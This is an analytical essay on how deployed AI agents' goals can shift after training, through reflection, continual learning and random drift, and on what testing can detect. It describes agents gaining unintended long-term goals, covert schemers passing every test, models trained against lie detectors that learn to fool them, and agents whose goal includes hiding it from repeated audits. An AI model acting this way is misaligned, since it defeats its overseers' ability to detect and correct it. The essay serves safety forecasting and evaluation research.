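Suppose a company runs many long-lived agents from one model, each with its own memory. The numbers here are invented. After training, 90% of the agents have the intended motivation, 9% seek reward, and 1% have an unintended long-term goal. In each period, such as a week, 0.5% of the agents with the intended motivation and 1% of the reward-seekers switch to the long-term goal.

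If no agent switches back, the intended motivation's share after 100 periods is 90% × 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 55%. Reward-seeking falls to 9% × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 3%, and the remaining agents have the long-term goal. Suppose instead that 10% of the agents with the long-term goal return to the intended motivation each period, perhaps because the software trims their context or someone clears their notes.

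| Motivation | At the start | After 100 periods, no return | After 100 periods, 10% return each period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 90% | 55% | 92% |
| Reward-seeking | 9% | 3% | 3% |
| Long-term goal | 1% | 42% | 5% |

The two futures have the same starting mix, so a test at the start can't distinguish them. Better training wouldn't help much either if it only removed the original 1%, because without any return, the long-term goal would still reach nearly 42%.

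Halving the rate at which changes begin, again without any return, would bring the 42% down to 24%. Letting each change last ten periods on average brings it down to 5%. When agents do return, the long-term goal's share eventually settles near

*a* / (*a* + *b*)

where *a* is the chance per period of switching to the goal and *b* the chance of switching back. With *a* at 0.5% and *b* at 10%, that is 4.8%. Only the ratio matters in this formula, so doubling *a* does exactly as much harm as halving *b*. How long a change lasts may still matter more in practice, because it varies over a much wider range. A conclusion can disappear after one reply or stay in a shared file for years.

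The example assumes that agents change independently, but an agent with the long-term goal might also pass it to others before returning to the intended motivation. If each such agent passes the goal to one other agent half the time, the share of agents with the goal settles near 8%. If each passes it to two others on average while few agents have it, the share settles a little above half. As with an infection, the outcome changes sharply once each agent with the goal passes it to more than one other on average.

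### Whether training predicts the reflection too

A defender of the selection model could reply that a model's chances of switching goals also come from training. Models reason during training, and a developer may train them on reasoning about rules or on an explanation of their values. A single account of selection might then predict both a model's initial goals and its later conclusions.

Predicting a system's goals from its training works when the training exercises include the system's reflection and score the results, but not when the system reflects on a question that never comes up in training, such as what tests are for. Developers can add any such question they think of, and the predictions improve as the exercises become more like the work the system does in deployment.

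A more general reason to trust predictions made from training is that reinforcement learning searches hard for motivations that score well, whereas the pressures on a file of notes are fairly weak. If training didn't produce a long-term goal, these weaker pressures probably won't either. This seems a good argument about which notes survive. It is less convincing about reflection, because a deployed agent would more naturally think about long-term consequences. A training exercise ends and its files disappear, but the payroll software will still be running next year and other instances will work on it.

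Even reflection that reward never shaped might be predictable from pretraining. Anthropic's *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) discusses the view that Claude is something like a character in an AI-generated story. On that view, a forecaster could use human writing to work out much of what such a character would conclude if it thought about its purpose. Stroganov's experiment fits this, since models that rewrote their own instructions mostly wrote down what they would have said anyway. But human writing contains loyal servants, rebels and mystics, and a forecaster also has to know which of these characters a model will adopt in a particular job. Knowledge of pretraining may therefore let a forecaster list plausible conclusions but not estimate how likely each one is.

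### Models that keep learning

The two-step account, in which training comes before deployment, describes models with frozen weights well enough. But many researchers are working on continual learning, in which an agent keeps acquiring knowledge and skills while it works. The updates can go into its weights or into stored text. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) proposes continual learning as a service, so that deployed agents can use accumulated experience to adapt to changing conditions.

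*Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* (Subramani, Arike and colleagues) asks which present safety techniques will get worse as agents become better at continual learning. One answer is safety training, because it would no longer come last. At present, a developer can end with it, and further training can undo it only if someone retrains the model. With continual learning, the agent goes on learning from its work for customers, which the developer doesn't choose. People who work on commission can become pushier over the years without deciding to, and an agent that learns from its sales figures might too.

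Two papers report changes of roughly this kind. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), a coding agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B received strategies distilled from its own earlier work, with no change to its weights. Its refusal rate for harmful instructions fell by 45%, and the success rate of those instructions rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The paper also suggests that a specific incident in an agent's memory can trigger such a change without a gradual build-up. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) reports that agents learning from experience abandoned the objectives people had given them for self-serving behaviour that brought local gains. Some changed through their own exploration and others by imitating the group.

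A prediction based on the 0.6% figure would have been badly wrong about the same agent a little later. But neither result shows agents reasoning their way to a new goal. The coding agent may just have learned to treat every request as a coding problem. The selection model would predict the drift towards rewarded behaviour if it were applied to the rewards available during deployment.

So selection continues after deployment starts, and it could even help limit the long-term goal. In the invented example without any switching back, suppose the company keeps training its agents, and each period of training cuts the long-term goal's share by a tenth relative to the other motivations. The goal again settles at about 5%, because selection removes it as fast as reflection produces it. But selection can only remove the goal if agents that have it do something that lowers their score. If they were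 schemers that behaved perfectly in scored work, training wouldn't reduce the goal's share, which would climb to 42% as before.

*Beyond Static Models* (2026) proposes treating alignment as a continuing process, partly because laws, users and ideas of good behaviour change. It gives the quantity that training should make small, in outline, as

loss = failure to meet current preferences + λ × distance from earlier approved behaviour − γ × use of stored past preferences

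A large λ holds the model close to its earlier versions. This would slow unwanted drift, but it would also preserve any faults in those versions and make wanted corrections harder.

With continual learning, reflection and selection also affect each other. If the payroll agent concludes on Monday that tests are only a proxy, it writes different code on Tuesday, and the algorithm strengthens or weakens whatever produced that code. A forecaster then has to predict reflection and selection in turn for each period, and errors in one prediction carry into the next. Training and deployment are mostly no longer separate, but the two causes are still worth distinguishing because reflection can add a new motivation, while selection changes the shares of existing ones.

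### Drift without an argument

Motivations might also change for no particular reason. *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* (Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, Redwood Research blog, November 2025) examines the Alignment Drift Hypothesis, which holds that an aligned system will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers keep selecting for alignment with fixed and unreliable measures.

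In one scenario, Agent-0 has a long-term memory. Sometimes it thinks about moral philosophy and deliberately revises its values. At other times it notices that its attitude to, say, democracy has changed and doesn't know why. Developers retrain the agents that their lie detectors flag, but those agents drift again. Agents that drift without setting off a detector keep their changed values, so undetectable misalignment becomes more common.

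Clymer and colleagues compare an aligned model to a warm pot in a cold room. The pot's warmth is a special arrangement of heat, and random motion destroys it unless a burner keeps running. But they point out that the same argument applies to *covert* misalignment. That is a special arrangement too, since the model has to be misaligned and still pass every test, so random changes should also destroy it.

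The argument for drift in one direction depends on three further claims. Covertly misaligned models must occupy far more of the space of possible weights than aligned ones. Paths must connect the two regions without a large loss of performance. Long training must also tend to end in the larger region, wherever it began. Nobody appears to have tested these claims.

Reflection doesn't need any such asymmetry. If instances of one model all find an argument persuasive, it can lead them to the same goal, even one that is very rare among possible goals. Doubts about random drift are therefore only partly reassuring about Agent-0's moral philosophy.

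Clymer and colleagues also built two toy models. In one, each of 10,000 simulated agents has its own chance of drifting per step and is either detectable or not. Developers remove the misaligned agents they can detect and replace them with aligned ones that inherit their traits from the current population. The number of aligned agents fell only logarithmically with the number of steps. By step *t*, most agents likely to drift before then have already drifted, so the rest each have very roughly a 1/*t* chance of drifting at the next step, and the sum of 1/*t* over the steps grows like a logarithm. As many agents would be lost between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 10 and 100. The result depended on how many of the initial agents were slow to drift. When few were, undetectable misalignment had time to build up first.

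If some memories or characters are steadier than others, removing the agents that change will leave the steadier agents. This is more hopeful than the example with fixed rates, where every agent with the same motivation was equally likely to change.

In the other toy model, a developer trains one model directly against a detector. Leaving out random noise, the detector reports

reading = alignment + bias, up to a maximum of 100%

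where bias is the amount by which the detector flatters the model. Raising either term improves the reading equally, so training raises both. Suppose small random nudges take ten points off a fully aligned model. Training then restores the reading to 100% by adding five points of real alignment and five of bias. After ten such rounds, the model is 50% aligned and the detector still reads 100%. Noise in the detector increases the bias even without any nudges, because the model scores better if it suppresses false alarms.

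The result changes if fooling the detector makes the model worse at its work. When Clymer and colleagues added a penalty for bias, alignment no longer fell to zero. A commenter concluded that developers should look for detectors that a model can evade only by losing ability, and that interpretability research (the study of what happens inside models) can help find them without explaining everything about a model.

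Clymer and colleagues collected mixed evidence on the hypothesis. They cite Qi and colleagues' finding that further training on harmless data can remove alignment training, and Cundy and colleagues' finding that training against lie detectors makes the detectors less effective. But DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning appears mostly benign, even though it had no training in honesty or harmlessness. Most misalignment they had seen looked like characters from pretraining or like behaviour that reinforcement learning had rewarded. They concluded that the hypothesis is probably false of current agents and will probably turn out to be either wrong or harmless in general.

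In a small experiment, researchers trained Llama 3 70B on ordinary instructions that neither rewarded nor discouraged good values, then gave it dilemmas such as whether to write misleading arguments against a law requiring off-switches for AI. Its alignment hardly changed. GPT-4o mini became more misaligned and then less so, which the researchers couldn't explain. Because any drift came from further training, the experiment provides little evidence about agents that change through deliberation.

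One commenter replied that the present good behaviour of language models is probably not the alignment that future developers will need to protect, and that better methods could allow for the weaknesses of today's methods. The same commenter expected that breaking a model's later training would make it behave more like the underlying pretrained model, which might be incoherent but would be unlikely to have a hidden plan. If rewards for finishing tasks produced coherent bad behaviour, the commenter would attribute it to training for the wrong goal, not to drift. Another commenter thought that misalignment grows with capability rather than with the amount of further training.

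The distinction between drift and training for the wrong goal matters for forecasting. The selection model is good at predicting training for the wrong goal, and reversion to the pretrained model is also roughly predictable. The hard case is an agent that thinks about its values and decides to revise them, which Clymer and colleagues mention only in passing.

### What tests can establish

A test before release can support conclusions about the motivations a model starts with, in contexts like those tested and over jobs of about the same length. As Mallen's essay for Redwood Research points out, companies often use such tests to judge the risk from a model throughout its internal use, but extending the conclusions that far needs its own evidence. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that audits before deployment can catch a model trained to sabotage the company openly. Such a model has its motive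 from the start, so this finding doesn't show whether audits can predict motives that develop during deployment.

Another post on Anthropic's alignment blog describes a plan called Bumpers, which relies on some known technique detecting dangerous misalignment before it causes irreversible harm, "perhaps, but not necessarily, before deployment". The plan therefore allows for motives that appear after deployment, provided that someone is still looking for them.

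A developer could get some evidence about the chances of switching by prompting agents to reflect before deployment. In the invented example, 0.5% of agents with the intended motivation switch in each period. Suppose that 10% of them examine their goals and 5% of those change them. A thousand ordinary one-period tests would produce about five switches, while a thousand tests that make the agent examine its goals would produce about fifty. With fifty cases, a developer could see whether the agents reach the same conclusion and whether it lasts.

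A test that found no changes of goal would also be informative, though less than it may seem. If none of 1,000 provoked reflections changed a goal, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% per reflection, the upper limit at 95% confidence. At that rate, if 10% of agents reflect in each period, 0.03% of all agents would change goals per period. After 100 periods with no switching back, about 3% would have changed.

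Prompting agents to reflect on their goals can't show how often they do so unprompted. Measuring that requires records of real work. An agent that a tester pushes into philosophy may also reason differently from one that starts philosophizing because its instructions conflict. If the developer trains the model on the worrying cases, the developer should keep some of the test prompts out of training. Otherwise, the training may only teach the model which conclusions to avoid writing down.

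Testing agents again during deployment measures how their goals have changed. A tester can copy a working agent together with its memory, give the copy the original tests, and compare its results with those of a fresh instance. Suppose the company in the example does this for every agent every ten periods, catches 80% of those with the long-term goal, and restores them to their original state. The share of agents with that goal would then rise to about 6% before each round of testing and fall to about 1% after it.

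That calculation assumes that an agent missed in one round may be caught in the next. If the same fifth of them escape every time, because their version of the goal includes hiding it, they accumulate. After 100 periods they would make up about 10% of all agents, and their share would still be rising. Repeating one test is therefore much less useful than changing the tests, as the toy models also suggest.

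A developer can easily restore an agent to an earlier state if everything it has learned since then is in text that can be deleted. If the learning is in the weights, the developer can go back to an earlier copy, but the skills the model has gained since then are lost. Every update also makes the last test results less relevant. In *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, a talk at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, Chan warns that many evaluation and alignment techniques assume a single static model and don't suit models that keep changing.

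Developers will find it hard to imitate a long-running agent before release. A developer can fill a memory with months of invented notes, but in a real memory each note influenced the work that led to the next one. The developer could instead let a small group of agents run ahead of the others. If that group has worked for fifty periods and the rest for ten, the developer has some warning of changes that take a long time to develop. A group of 100 agents would probably reveal a change that affects one agent in twenty, but it would almost certainly miss changes as rare as the ones that worry Mallen.
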